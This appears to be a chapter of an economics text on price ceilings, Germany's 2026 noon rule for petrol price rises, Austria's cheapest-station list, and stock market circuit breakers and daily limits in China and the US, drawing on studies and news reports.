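Prices fell much less than in the two-trader example, partly because costs and values were closer together, but small price changes had large effects on profits. When each trader had several units and bids above the ceiling were rejected, the price fell by 3%, buyers' profits rose by 37% and sellers' profits fell by 38%.

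The effect on efficiency depended on what the auction did with bids above the ceiling. Suppose a seller with no costs faces two buyers, who value the item at 100 and 40, and the ceiling is 40, the lowest price that clears this market. If the auction rejects higher bids, only 40% of the high-value buyer's random bids are valid, while all of the low-value buyer's are. The low-value buyer therefore gets the item in about 1/1.4 = 71% of cases, and efficiency is roughly (0.4 × 100 + 1 × 40)/1.4 = 57%. In Gode and Sunder's simulations of this case, efficiency was about 91% without a ceiling. It dropped to 55.5% when the auction rejected bids above the ceiling, but stayed at 91% when the auction lowered those bids to 40.

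A ceiling can also raise efficiency by keeping out high-cost sellers. In a market with one buyer who values the item at 100 and two sellers with costs of 0 and 60, lowering the ceiling towards 60 raised efficiency from 91% to nearly 100%, because the higher-cost seller lost its chance to trade. Gode and Sunder conclude that non-binding ceilings increase efficiency overall in the markets they took from the human experiments. Their figures support this only where the auction lowers bids above the ceiling; where it rejects those bids, efficiency was unchanged or fell by one or two percentage points.

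### What the programs show about rules and intelligence

The random programs reproduced five of the seven effects that Gode and Sunder list from the human experiments, including the low early prices and the shift in profits. They could not reproduce the overshooting, because that requires traders to remember the old ceiling, or the lasting differences in bargaining skill, because all the programs bargain alike. A rule can therefore move prices without anyone reacting to it. Human traders may also have bargained differently under the ceiling, so this does not prove that their prices fell for the same reason.

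Intelligence seems to have weakened the ceiling's effect in auctions. People who had learned what the good was worth ignored a non-binding ceiling, while the random programs started afresh each period and never corrected their prices. But real markets keep changing, and Gode and Sunder point out that authorities often impose price limits in a crisis, when traders have had no time to learn the new conditions.

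Among credit-card issuers, intelligence would have had the opposite effect. A bank that holds its rate at the ceiling must remember what its rivals charged and expect them to punish a cut. Random bidders can do neither. But the learning programs of Calvano and colleagues developed a form of retaliation by trial and error, and some language-model sellers can also sustain high prices. So if prices fall when an operator tests a ceiling on simple programs, the operator can't assume they will also fall among more capable ones.

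### Posted prices, auctions and the number of sellers

Where sellers post prices, as card issuers do, buyers can only accept or refuse. A seller at the ceiling has reason to lower its price only if a rival does or customers leave, so a few sellers who expect to compete for years may be able to keep their prices there. In a double auction, buyers also name prices, and each ask at the ceiling competes with lower asks and with bids from buyers who hope to pay less. The ceiling is therefore a poor price for sellers to aim for, and the statistical effect can lower prices.

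The market's rules are only part of the explanation. Coursey and Smith tested price controls in a posted-price market in 1983 and, according to Gode and Sunder, also found no focal-point effect. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that auction prices consistently moved away from the competitive level when traders were given market power. The evidence that ceilings raise prices comes from posted-price markets outside the laboratory, and in the credit-card study it is strongest where a few issuers dominated. With many sellers, or in an open auction where nobody has much market power, a non-binding ceiling is more likely to lower prices for a time or do nothing than to raise them.

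The price of a good that people can store also depends on what they expect it to be worth later. Suppose a pollution permit will be worth either 20 or 60 next year, with equal probability. Ignoring interest and risk, it is worth 40 today. A ceiling of 50 would reduce the better outcome to 50 and today's value to 35, even though the permit was already selling below the ceiling. A floor of 30 would instead raise the worse outcome to 30 and today's value to 45. Salant, Shobe and Uler (2018) cite laboratory experiments in which raising a price floor increased the market price of emissions permits, even though the new floor was still below the market price.

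A government that finds sellers clustering at a ceiling can repeal it, as happened with the fruit and vegetable markups, or threaten a tighter one. In November 1991 US federal lawmakers threatened a binding cap on credit-card rates. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, found that rates then fell, and fell more at larger and more politically visible issuers. When an issuer announced a cut, its share price and its rivals' rose by an unusual amount, which did not happen after similar cuts at other times. Investors may have believed that each cut made the cap less likely.

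The threat worked much like an incentive-based rule. Issuers could still charge what state law allowed, but high rates increased the risk of a federal cap. Small issuers had little reason to cut their rates, because those rates would hardly influence Congress and they would benefit from the large issuers' cuts anyway. Such pressure lasts only as long as issuers believe lawmakers might carry out the threat.

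## One price rise a day: German petrol stations in 2026

Germany's noon rule, in force since 1 April 2026, lets petrol stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon, and cut them at any time. It limits how often prices can rise but sets no ceiling on them. The agents here are firms, many of which use software to set their prices. Lawmakers wanted to make prices easier to compare and to curb sudden jumps. Prices did become more predictable, but an early study found that margins on petrol rose.

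### Twenty price changes a day

Germany has about 15,000 petrol stations. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a concentrated market in which six companies make 84% of sales. Since 2013 all stations have had to report their prices almost in real time to a transparency unit at the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, and price-comparison apps show the data to drivers. Rival stations can see the data too, so a station that cuts its price can expect them to respond quickly.

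Prices moved in what economists call Edgeworth cycles. Stations undercut one another in small steps until little profit remains. Then one raises its price sharply and the others follow. The number of cycles grew from one a day to seven or eight, and by early 2026 a typical station was changing its prices more than 20 times a day. Together, the stations made prices impossible to follow, though none had set out to do so.

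Software made such frequent changes practical. Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026), in *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise*, describe automated pricing as the norm among German fuel sellers and warn that it can help them use public price data to coordinate. The software became widely available in 2017, but nobody had a list of the stations using it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly, for example because they started responding to rivals much faster.

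Stations that adopted the software increased their margins only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both adopted it. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations with no rivals, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. It could have done so by retaliating against price cuts, which is how the learning programs of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high. The German evidence is less direct, because the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software.

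### Why a limit on rises can push prices up

The noon rule was a response to a fuel price crisis. The US and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. By mid-March, petrol in Germany cost about €2.20 a litre and diesel about €2.30 (Gregor, 2026, *High Noon*). The economics minister announced the rule on 11 March, parliament passed it on 26 March, and it took effect on 1 April. Germany modelled the rule on Austria's, which had limited stations to one price rise a day since 2009, first at midnight and from 2011 at noon.

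A seller that can raise its price only once a day has good reason to start high. Suppose a station doesn't know whether the best price for the next 24 hours will be €2.10 or €2.20, because that depends on its rivals and on wholesale prices. If it starts at €2.10 and €2.20 proves right, it gives up 10 cents on every litre until noon the next day. It loses much less money by starting too high, because it can cut its price after losing a few customers.

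The rule also makes price cuts more expensive. Suppose a station earns 12 cents a litre and expects to sell 1,000 litres between 5 p.m. and 8 p.m., for a profit of €120. If it cuts its price by 2 cents, it will sell 1,300 litres and earn €130. Without the noon rule, it can make the cut, gain €10 and return to its old price at 8 p.m. With the rule, the lower price also applies to the 1,500 litres it will sell overnight and the next morning. If the cut attracts no extra customers in those hours, it costs the station €30, for an overall loss of €20.

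The economist Justus Haucap, later a co-author of the study by Jung and colleagues, raised this problem before the law passed. In a statement to a parliamentary committee, *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung im Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie*, Haucap (2026) suggested allowing the rise at about 8 p.m. instead. In the example, a cut at 5 p.m. would then last only three hours, and the station would again gain €10 from it. Haucap also pointed out that many drivers had learned to refuel between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., when fuel used to be cheapest, and that more stations might close at night if they could not raise their prices for those hours.

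A fixed hour for price rises may also help stations coordinate. In an ordinary cycle, the first station to raise its price loses customers until the others follow, so each would rather wait. Under the rule, they can all raise prices together at noon, and a station that holds back must wait until the next day. Software can still match a rival's cut at once, so undercutting may win few customers.

Drivers' responses work in the other direction. Once drivers know that fuel is cheapest just before noon, some will wait, and stations must compete for them. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. *Austrian-Style Gasoline Price Regulation* (Obradovits, 2014) models the Austrian rule and finds that sellers shift their prices between periods and earn the same expected profit as before. Consumers are still worse off in the model, because some endure the inconvenience of waiting for a lower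 price. Jung and colleagues also cite a 2026 model by Denter in which a one-sided rule may raise average prices or leave them unchanged.

### The first two weeks

Jung and colleagues measured how margins changed from 18 March to 15 April, two weeks on either side of the change, using prices from nearly every station in the country. From each pump price they subtracted taxes and fees, then the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region, a major trading hub. At a pump price of €2.20 for petrol, taxes and fees come to about €1.15, which leaves €1.05. If the wholesale price is 90 cents, the margin is 15 cents.

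All stations came under the rule on the same day, so the researchers could not compare regulated stations with unregulated ones, as Diamond and colleagues did with San Francisco's buildings. They used an interrupted time series, which looks for a break in the data at the moment a policy starts. In simplified form, their equation is

margin = station average + b₁ × After + b₂ × day + b₃ × (After × day) + calendar effects

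where After is 0 before 1 April and 1 from then on. The trend before the rule is b₂, the change in that trend is b₃, and b₁ is the sudden jump attributed to the rule. The calendar effects cover weekdays, public holidays and school holidays.

For petrol, the estimated jump was 5.7 cents a litre (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8 cents) when the equation included all the calendar effects, and up to 6.4 cents when it left some out. Value added tax applies to the margin too, so an extra 6 cents adds about 7 cents a litre to the pump price, or about €3.50 to the price of a 50-litre tank. Day-by-day estimates peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6.

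The estimate for diesel was 2.3 cents, with an interval from about −3 to 7 cents. The study therefore found no clear effect on diesel, but an increase as large as the one for petrol is still within that range. Jung and colleagues suggest that diesel drivers may respond more strongly to prices, and that sellers may have hesitated to raise diesel, which was already unusually expensive, above €2.50.

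Petrol margins rose by about 0.8 cents more at brands with fewer than 50 stations than at those with 400 or more. The researchers attribute this difference to large companies worrying more about regulators and their reputations. Margins at the large brands still rose by more than 5 cents, so the paper's conclusion overstates the contrast when it describes the increase as concentrated among small brands. Petrol margins also rose more in southern Germany (by 1.2 cents) and in the east (by 0.7 to 0.9 cents) than in the west, although the paper's introduction describes the effect in the east as weaker or absent.

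### How much of the increase came from the rule

The method assumes that, without the rule, margins would have continued on their earlier path. If petrol margins had been about to rise by 4 cents anyway, the estimate would wrongly include those 4 cents in the rule's effect. Having over 420,000 petrol observations does little to prevent this error, because a nationwide change affects all the stations at once. The researchers allow for such shared shocks when they calculate the uncertainty, but with only about four weeks of data they cannot rule out another cause that began at the same time.

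Easter traffic may explain part of the early peak, since Good Friday fell on the third day of the rule and Easter Monday on the sixth. It doesn't explain the increase that remained in the following week well. War is a more serious problem. Before the rule, diesel margins had ranged from about 15 cents below their 31 March level to 5 cents above it, so there was no stable trend to compare later margins with. Petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their level on that day, which makes the petrol result much more credible.

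*Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government's reply to a parliamentary question, describes a shorter-lived increase. It reports that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped sharply to about its late-March level. This seems to contradict the study, in which petrol margins were still nearly 6 cents higher in mid-April.

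The two measures may differ because they use different wholesale prices. According to the same reply, the gap between crude oil and wholesale petrol prices rose in early April and stayed up. If wholesalers in Germany raised their prices relative to those in Rotterdam, the study's retail margin would include the increase, but the government's pump–wholesale gap would not. The extra money would then have gone to refiners and wholesalers, which the noon rule does not regulate. This would fit Haucap's view that refineries hold most of the market power in the fuel business. But it is only a possible explanation, since the government gave no figures for the pump–wholesale gap, did not separate petrol from diesel in describing it, and was defending its own law.

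The study is therefore good evidence that petrol became more expensive relative to international wholesale prices in early April, but weaker evidence that the noon rule caused this. It does not support the hope that the rule would lower prices. Five months later, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the rule had still not done so.

Western Australia's experience suggests that early results may not last. In 2001 the state introduced a stricter rule, under which stations set a price each day and could neither raise nor lower it for 24 hours. Breiderhoff and Dewenter, citing research by Wang, report that prices fell at first because the rule disrupted coordination, but that sellers then learned to coordinate again. Germany's rule apparently raised prices at first, and that effect could also fade as stations learn how their rivals behave under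 it.

### Cheap mornings and expensive afternoons

The rule made prices easier to follow, as intended. The German federal government reported that the average station used to change its prices 20 to 22 times a day and now changes them six or seven times, with only one increase. The seven or eight daily price cycles became one. Fuel is now cheapest between about 7 a.m. and noon and most expensive between noon and 4 p.m., so drivers no longer need an app to choose a good time to buy, though an app still helps them choose a station.

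Gregor compared petrol prices on the last day before the rule and the first day under it. The table shows the average price per litre in euros.

| Time | 31 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight–3 a.m. | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| 3–6 a.m. | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| 6–9 a.m. | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 9 a.m.–noon | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Noon–3 p.m. | 2.16 | 2.22 |
| 3–6 p.m. | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| 6–9 p.m. | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| 9 p.m.–midnight | 2.18 | 2.16 |

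The single rise at noon was several times larger than any of the rises it replaced, and prices fell more slowly after it than they had the day before. But prices were already 5 cents higher in the early hours of 1 April, before the first noon rise. Stations may have raised prices late on 31 March because they knew they could not do so again until noon. Prices may also have been rising anyway, which a comparison of two days cannot rule out.

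The longer study found a similar daily pattern. Compared with the change at midnight, petrol margins fell by about 5 cents at 7 a.m. and rose by about 4 cents at noon. These figures show how the rule changed the way margins varied over the day, but not whether mornings became cheaper than before. For example, if the midnight margin rose by 6 cents, the 7 a.m. margin rose by about 1 cent.

Although prices changed less often, the ADAC, Germany's main motoring club, found in June that the difference between the day's highest and lowest prices had never been so large, according to Tageblatt's *ADAC* (2026). A driver who can refuel at 11 a.m. benefits, while one who needs fuel at 1 p.m. on a long journey pays more than before. Lower Saxony's economics minister, Grant Hendrik Tonne, argued that the timing of the daily price rise puts employees and medium-sized businesses at a disadvantage and,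 like Haucap, proposed moving the rise to 8 p.m.

Most of the extra money that drivers pay in the afternoon goes to sellers, so it is not an efficiency loss. The loss comes from what drivers do to avoid paying it. A driver who makes a special trip at 11 a.m. to save €3 on a tank may use €2 worth of time and fuel, which benefits nobody. But drivers who used to watch an app all day for the lowest price now save that effort. Nobody has measured whether the time saved exceeds the time lost.

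### Thousands of violations and a €55 penalty

Germany enforces the noon rule but does not regiment it, so a station can still break it by raising its price at 5 p.m. The station must report the new price to the transparency unit, which passes suspected violations to the authorities of the federal states. Monitoring is almost free because the reporting system already existed, but punishing violators has proved much harder.

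In the first month, fewer than 3% of all price changes broke the timing rule, according to the Bundesregierung. Well over 90% of these violations fell between 11.30 a.m. and 12.30 p.m., which the government attributed partly to technical problems with the new system. Even a small percentage means many violations when 15,000 stations each change the prices of three fuels several times a day. Mittelstand Cafe's *12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen in Sachsen-Anhalt massenhaft verletzt* (2026) reported that Saxony-Anhalt had recorded about 10,000 deviations by July, with 151 of its 450 stations affected in April alone. Tageblatt's *12-Uhr-Regel nicht eingehalten* (2026) reported that Schleswig-Holstein was reviewing more than 21,000 suspected cases in August.

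Lower Saxony was the first state to penalise stations. It issued about 1,900 warnings for April to some 250 stations, at €55 each (Funk 2026, *Gegen 12-Uhr Regel verstoßen*). That is roughly €105,000 in total, or a little over €400 per station. Breaking the rule can be profitable at this level of fine. The station in the earlier example sells 2,500 litres between 5 p.m. and noon the next day, so an illegal rise of 5 cents per litre would bring in up to €125. Tonne announced heavier fines for violations in May and warned that they could increase further.

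The law allows fines of up to €100,000, which would deter almost any station that expected to pay them. By October, however, a district authority in Hamburg had opened only 27 proceedings, against four companies that set prices for stations. Radio Hamburg's *Erste Verfahren in Hamburg wegen 12-Uhr-Regel eingeleitet* reports that the authority examined more than 1.5 million price records from April to September and found about 39,000 possible deviations. Nearly 9,800 violations remained after it disregarded rises between 11.59 a.m. and 12.30 p.m. The number of proceedings was small partly because the authority was pursuing only violations at stations within Hamburg. Brandenburg opened its first proceedings in November, according to MOZ's *Warum Spritpreis-Sünder kaum zittern müssen* (roughly, "why fuel-price offenders have little to fear", 2026).

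The rule also burdens honest sellers. In June UNITI, a fuel trade association, complained of the administrative and technical work and said that the government had still not issued the regulation needed to apply the rule with legal certainty. In August more than two thirds of independent stations surveyed by another association wanted to abolish the rule, according to *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). This is surprising if small brands gained the most from it. Their higher margins may have faded after April, or they may have lost customers. An association's survey is also not a neutral measure of opinion.

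### Austria's list of the cheapest stations

Germany adopted Austria's limit on price rises but not its rule for displaying prices. Austria's official price-comparison website shows the ten stations nearest to a driver but gives prices for only the five cheapest. This rule is incentive-based, because a station may charge whatever it likes but becomes less visible if its price is high. Haucap compared it to the competition among online shops for the first page of Google's results.

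Suppose a station sells 3,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents a litre, for a profit of €360, and is the sixth cheapest of ten. If it must cut its price by 2 cents to get onto the list, its margin falls to 10 cents and it needs to sell 3,600 litres to earn the same profit. The cut pays if being listed raises its sales by more than 20%. The station it pushes off the list then has the same reason to cut its own price. This pressure continues even when all prices are high, because a station's place on the list depends only on how its price compares with the others.

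The list may also make collusion harder. When an app shows every price, a station can use it to check whether its rivals are keeping their prices up. A partial list shows it fewer of the high prices. Haucap cites, as do Breiderhoff and Dewenter, *Market Transparency and Consumer Search* (Martin, 2024) as evidence that showing only the lowest prices strengthens competition. Martin's data come from Germany, where apps show all prices, so this is only a prediction of the listing rule's effect there.

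Studies of Austria itself are less conclusive. One found that the original 2009 limit on rises lowered prices, especially for petrol, but that the effect faded. Another, by Breiderhoff, Dewenter and Bernhardt, found no significant effect from the 2009 limit but lower prices after the 2011 revision. Austria introduced the transparency measure at around the same time as the revision, so that measure may have caused the fall. However, the revision also moved the permitted rise from midnight to noon, and Breiderhoff and Dewenter conclude that the effects are almost impossible to separate.

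The list withholds information from drivers who would pay a cent more at a convenient station if they knew its price. Private websites and apps in Austria now show more prices than the official list, which helps those drivers but reduces the penalty for charging more. A government could restrict what apps may publish, as Haucap proposed for Germany, but the incentive would then depend on a hard limit on information. German lawmakers left this restriction out, so their rule discourages late price cuts without adding a reward for low prices.

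In March 2026, Austria was planning a tighter limit of three price rises a week. Haucap warned that this could backfire, because rarer changes tend to make coordination easier and because wholesale prices change daily. A station that had to wait two or three days to pass on a higher cost would probably charge more from the start to cover the risk.

### From a limit on timing to a limit on price

The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, considered the noon rule in September 2026. RTL's *Bundesrat will umstrittene Tankregel abschaffen* (2026) reported support there for abolishing it, and the ADAC called for its end. The rule remained in force through the autumn, as the new proceedings in Hamburg and Brandenburg show, but politicians turned to stronger measures. Rundschau Online's *Bundesrat gibt grünes Licht für neuen Tankrabatt* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat approved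 a three-month cut in fuel tax on 25 September.

An earlier tax cut, in May and June, had lowered prices more directly than the noon rule. Sellers passed most of it on to drivers, according to *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), which summarises a report by the competition authority. But tax cuts are expensive, and Haucap objects that they also subsidise people who don't need help, such as Porsche owners.

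The governing coalition's leaders had meanwhile agreed to seek a price cap by the start of 2027 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Reiche-Plan für Spritpreisdeckel sieht Hürden vor*, 2026). On 2 December the cabinet adopted drafts for a temporary maximum price, which would also apply to motorway stations (Rundschau Online, *Bundesregierung verschärft Regeln für Spritpreisdeckel*, 2026). Economists doubt the cap will work (Koch, *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet*, 2026). One danger is that stations will treat the maximum as a target, as the credit-card issuers seem to have done.

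The cap is due to begin in January. The law requires an evaluation of the noon rule after its first year, in spring 2027. The evaluators will have to separate the rule's effect from those of two tax cuts, a war and possibly the price cap, and they will still have no exempt German stations to compare with.

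## Trading halts: China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

A circuit breaker stops all trading once prices have moved by a set amount, whereas Germany's noon rule restricts when a petrol station may raise its price but lets drivers buy at any time. It applies to all investors, including individuals, pension funds and trading programs. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, two of which had ended early. In March 2020 the US circuit breaker halted trading four times, and each time the market reopened and stayed open until the end of the day.

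### Why exchanges stop trading

US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a single day. One argument for them is that traders in a fast market know too little about the prices they will get. Greenwald and Stein (1991) argue in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* that neither of the usual kinds of order lets traders account for all the information they need, so prices can be badly wrong when order volume is very large.

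Suppose a share is worth about $50 and a wave of selling has pushed its last reported price down to $44. A buyer would pay $44, but the report may be several seconds old, and an order to buy at the best available price might go through at $44 or at $52. The buyer could set a maximum price, but without knowing how many shares other people are about to sell. If this uncertainty deters enough buyers, the price keeps falling. During a halt, the exchange can collect orders, publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and then carry out all the trades at a single price.

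Halts can also interrupt sales that cause further sales. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, and others sell early because they expect this. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares the process to a bank run. A pause gives brokers time to get new instructions or more money from their clients, as *Critical Market Crashes* explains. But if prices are falling because companies have become less valuable, a halt only postpones the fall and blocks useful trades.

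*Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examines a small stock market that had circuit breakers during the crash of October 1987. The breakers reduced the initial loss and the next morning's surplus of sell orders, but had no effect on how prices responded in the long run. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that France, Switzerland and Israel, which had strict circuit breakers at the time, had some of the largest cumulative losses. The comparison between countries is crude, but both findings fit the view that a halt can slow a fall without making it smaller.

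### The magnet effect

A halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. Investors who have to sell would normally spread their orders over time, but when they expect a halt they sell sooner, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The idea comes from a 1994 model by Subrahmanyam, summarised by Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

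Suppose a fund must sell 10,000 shares today to repay customers. If it sells them all within an hour, it pushes the price down by 10 cents and loses 10,000 × $0.10 = $1,000. If it sells 5,000 in each of two hours, it pushes the price down by only 5 cents each time and loses $250 an hour, or $500 in total. But if the market closes after the first hour, the fund cannot repay its customers on time, which costs it $2,000. With a 5% chance of closure, the average cost of splitting the sale is

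250 + 0.95 × 250 + 0.05 × 2,000 = $587.50,

so the fund splits it. With a 50% chance, the average cost rises to $1,375, and the fund sells everything immediately. The price then falls by 10 cents in the first hour instead of 5. If many funds do the same, the closure they fear becomes more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that borrowing can produce a magnet effect even if nobody has to raise cash. Its model has two investors who disagree about what the stock market will be worth at the end of the day. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of their valuations, weighted by their wealth. If an optimist with 90% of the wealth values the market at $100 and a pessimist with the other 10% values it at $98, the price is about $99.80. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares, and adjusts this holding as prices change.

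If trading stops for the rest of the day, the optimist can no longer adjust. Bad news during the closure could leave the shares worth less than the loan, so the optimist must sell shares to repay it before the market closes. The pessimist will pay only $98, so that becomes the price at closure, however little wealth the pessimist has. In the example, the price falls by $1.80 without any news about the companies. The drop is larger when there are fewer pessimists, because the earlier price was closer to $100.

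Investors foresee this drop, so prices begin to fall before they reach the threshold. In one calculation, Chen, Petukhov and Wang assume underlying volatility of 3% a day and a threshold 5% below the opening price. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility near the threshold is 6%, compared with little more than 3% without a circuit breaker. The extra volatility makes the price more likely to hit the threshold within the next 10 or 30 minutes. The effect is weaker later in the day, when a closure would be shorter. With a quarter of the day left, volatility peaks at 4.5%.

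In the model, a circuit breaker also has benefits. It makes the day's highest and lowest prices less likely to differ by more than 6%, which could spare some borrowers from having to sell, though it makes differences of 4.5% to 6% more likely. It also limits the losses of investors who trade on mistaken beliefs. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), concludes that a circuit breaker lowers investors' overall welfare when they trade mainly to share risk, but may raise it when they trade mainly on irrational speculation.

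In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, so the model fits a 15-minute pause less well. It also fits best when investors hold few safe assets compared with shares. If safe bonds are plentiful and optimists own most of the wealth, a circuit breaker in the model can raise prices and reduce volatility, but the economists think the US supply of such bonds is too small for this to happen.

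### Four days in January 2016

China's CSI 300 index, which covers 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August 2015. The securities regulator proposed a circuit breaker in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index rose or fell by 5% from the previous day's close, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. If the move reached 7%, the markets closed for the day.

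On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, a survey of manufacturers showed conditions worsening for the tenth month in a row, according to IHS Markit's *Chinese ‘circuit break’ sends FTSE, S&P lower* (2016). A ban on sales by large shareholders was also about to expire, and Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that some analysts expected them to sell over 1 trillion yuan of shares. By 1.12 p.m. the index was down 5%, and trading halted for 15 minutes. By 1.33 p.m. the fall had reached 7% and the markets had closed. Trading volume was the highest of the day in the few minutes between the halt and the closure, as investors tried to get out, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

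On Thursday 7 January the index fell 5% by 9.42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed at 9.57 and ended for the day about a minute later. The 29 minutes in the title of Cendrowski (2016), *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes*, include the 15-minute halt, so investors could trade for only about 14 minutes. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since 31 December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January, saying it had amplified volatility. Over its four days in force, the rule had closed the markets for about five and a half of their normal 16 trading hours.

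The small distance between the thresholds helps explain why the second halt followed the first so quickly. Suppose that after the first halt the index moves at random for the rest of the day, with a standard deviation σ of 3 percentage points. The chance of it falling another d points at some point before the close is 2 × (1 − Φ(d/σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 50% for China's gap of 2 points and about 5% for a gap of 6 points. The example of the fund uses these two probabilities. The fund would sell everything immediately under the Chinese rule but spread its sales if the second threshold were further away.

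In the summer of 2015, the CSI 300 rose or fell by at least 5% 20 times, and half of those moves exceeded 7%, according to a news report reproduced in Fuller Treacy Money's *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks*. An investor waiting for trading to resume after a 5% move could therefore expect a roughly even chance that the market would close, even without accounting for panic among other investors.

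China's 2016 thresholds were almost the same as those the United States had abandoned in 1998. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points (4.5%) in the Dow Jones halted US trading for half an hour. Twenty-four minutes after the market reopened, the loss reached 550 points and trading closed for the day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the consensus afterwards that the thresholds were too low and that setting them so close together may have added to selling after the first halt. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 US exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

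### Evidence of a magnet effect in China

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in minute-by-minute prices of CSI 300 futures, contracts that follow the index. They compared the last ten trading days of 2015 with the four days under the circuit breaker, excluding trading after the first halt on 4 and 7 January. Futures prices did not become more likely to fall as the index approached the 5% threshold. Even within one percentage point of the threshold, prices fell in only about half of the minutes. Ordinary volatility did not rise near the threshold either.

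Sudden price jumps, however, did become more common. The researchers found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the circuit breaker and 10 in 624 minutes under it, an increase from 0.5% to 1.6% of minutes. Under the circuit breaker, each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump by about 1.2 percentage points. The number of contracts traded also rose near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders hardly changed. This would be expected if investors were hurrying to trade.

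Jumps may become more common in any steep fall. To check this, Jian and colleagues applied the same method to 19–26 June 2015, when the index twice fell by more than 5% and there was no circuit breaker. They found no statistically significant link between jumps and an imaginary threshold, but the June estimate was in the same direction as the January one and almost half as large. For futures on a second index, the SSE 50, the June estimate was larger than the January one, although the link was stronger in January when the researchers counted only downward jumps. With so few jumps, the difference between the two months could be due to chance.

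The paper also assumes that no major economic news arrived during the four days, which is doubtful because IHS Markit attributed the first day's fall to the factory survey and the end of the sales ban. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what would have happened without the circuit breaker.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found a magnet effect near the thresholds, and found that prices adjusted to information with a delay. But another analysis of intraday data found no magnet effect in those four days. Researchers have only two days of halts to study and can easily reach different results by measuring different things.

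Wang and colleagues also found spillovers between A shares, which trade in yuan, and B shares, which trade in foreign currency. This is a form of displacement, because disturbance in one group of shares reaches investors in the other. Some selling also moved abroad, since investors who could no longer sell in China could sell a US-traded fund that tracks the CSI 300. The fund fell by nearly 9% after the Chinese markets closed on 4 January with the index down 7%, according to *China stocks rout on first market day of 2016* (2016). The two-point difference only roughly measures the fall that the closure postponed, because a fund can also trade below the value of the shares it holds.

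### Pushing a share to its daily limit

China's exchanges also limit how far the price of a single share can move in a day. The limit is 10% for ordinary shares and 5% for shares in companies that the exchange has marked for "special treatment", usually after two years of losses. Trading can continue at the limit price but not beyond it.

Large investors found a way to profit from this rule. Suppose a share closed yesterday at 10 yuan and has risen to 10.80 on good news. A large investor buys until the price reaches the limit of 11 yuan. Anyone willing to pay more has to wait until the next morning, when buyers push the opening price to 11.40 and the large investor sells to them. On a million shares bought at an average of 10.90, the profit is 500,000 yuan. The price later falls back, and the new owners lose money.

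*Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in account records from the Shenzhen exchange. On days when a share hit its upper limit, investors with over 10 million yuan in shares bought, as a group, 0.69% of the company's freely traded shares. The next day they sold 0.51%. Small investors sold on the first day and bought on the second. Prices rose again on the second day, mostly at the opening, and fell back in the long run. This did not happen after gains just under 10%, so large gains alone don't explain it.

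The strategy became a bigger problem when the limit was tighter. Chen, Gao and colleagues followed 119 companies that received special-treatment status between 2012 and 2015. Investors can usually predict the change two or three months ahead from a company's quarterly results, but the limit falls from 10% to 5% only when the status becomes official. Large investors did not start buying at a 5% gain and selling the next day until the limit fell. Daily gains above 4% also became more frequent after that. The companies' troubles could also have made their shares more volatile, but the market mostly knew about those troubles beforehand. A tighter limit also takes less money to reach, since the large investor in the example would need to push the price only to 10.50.

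The researchers found no equivalent strategy at the lower limit, probably because it would require selling borrowed shares, which is difficult in China. The effect of limits on individual shares is also disputed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that Chinese limits calm trading as a price approaches them. Both findings could be true if trading calms in most shares while large investors push some others to the limit.

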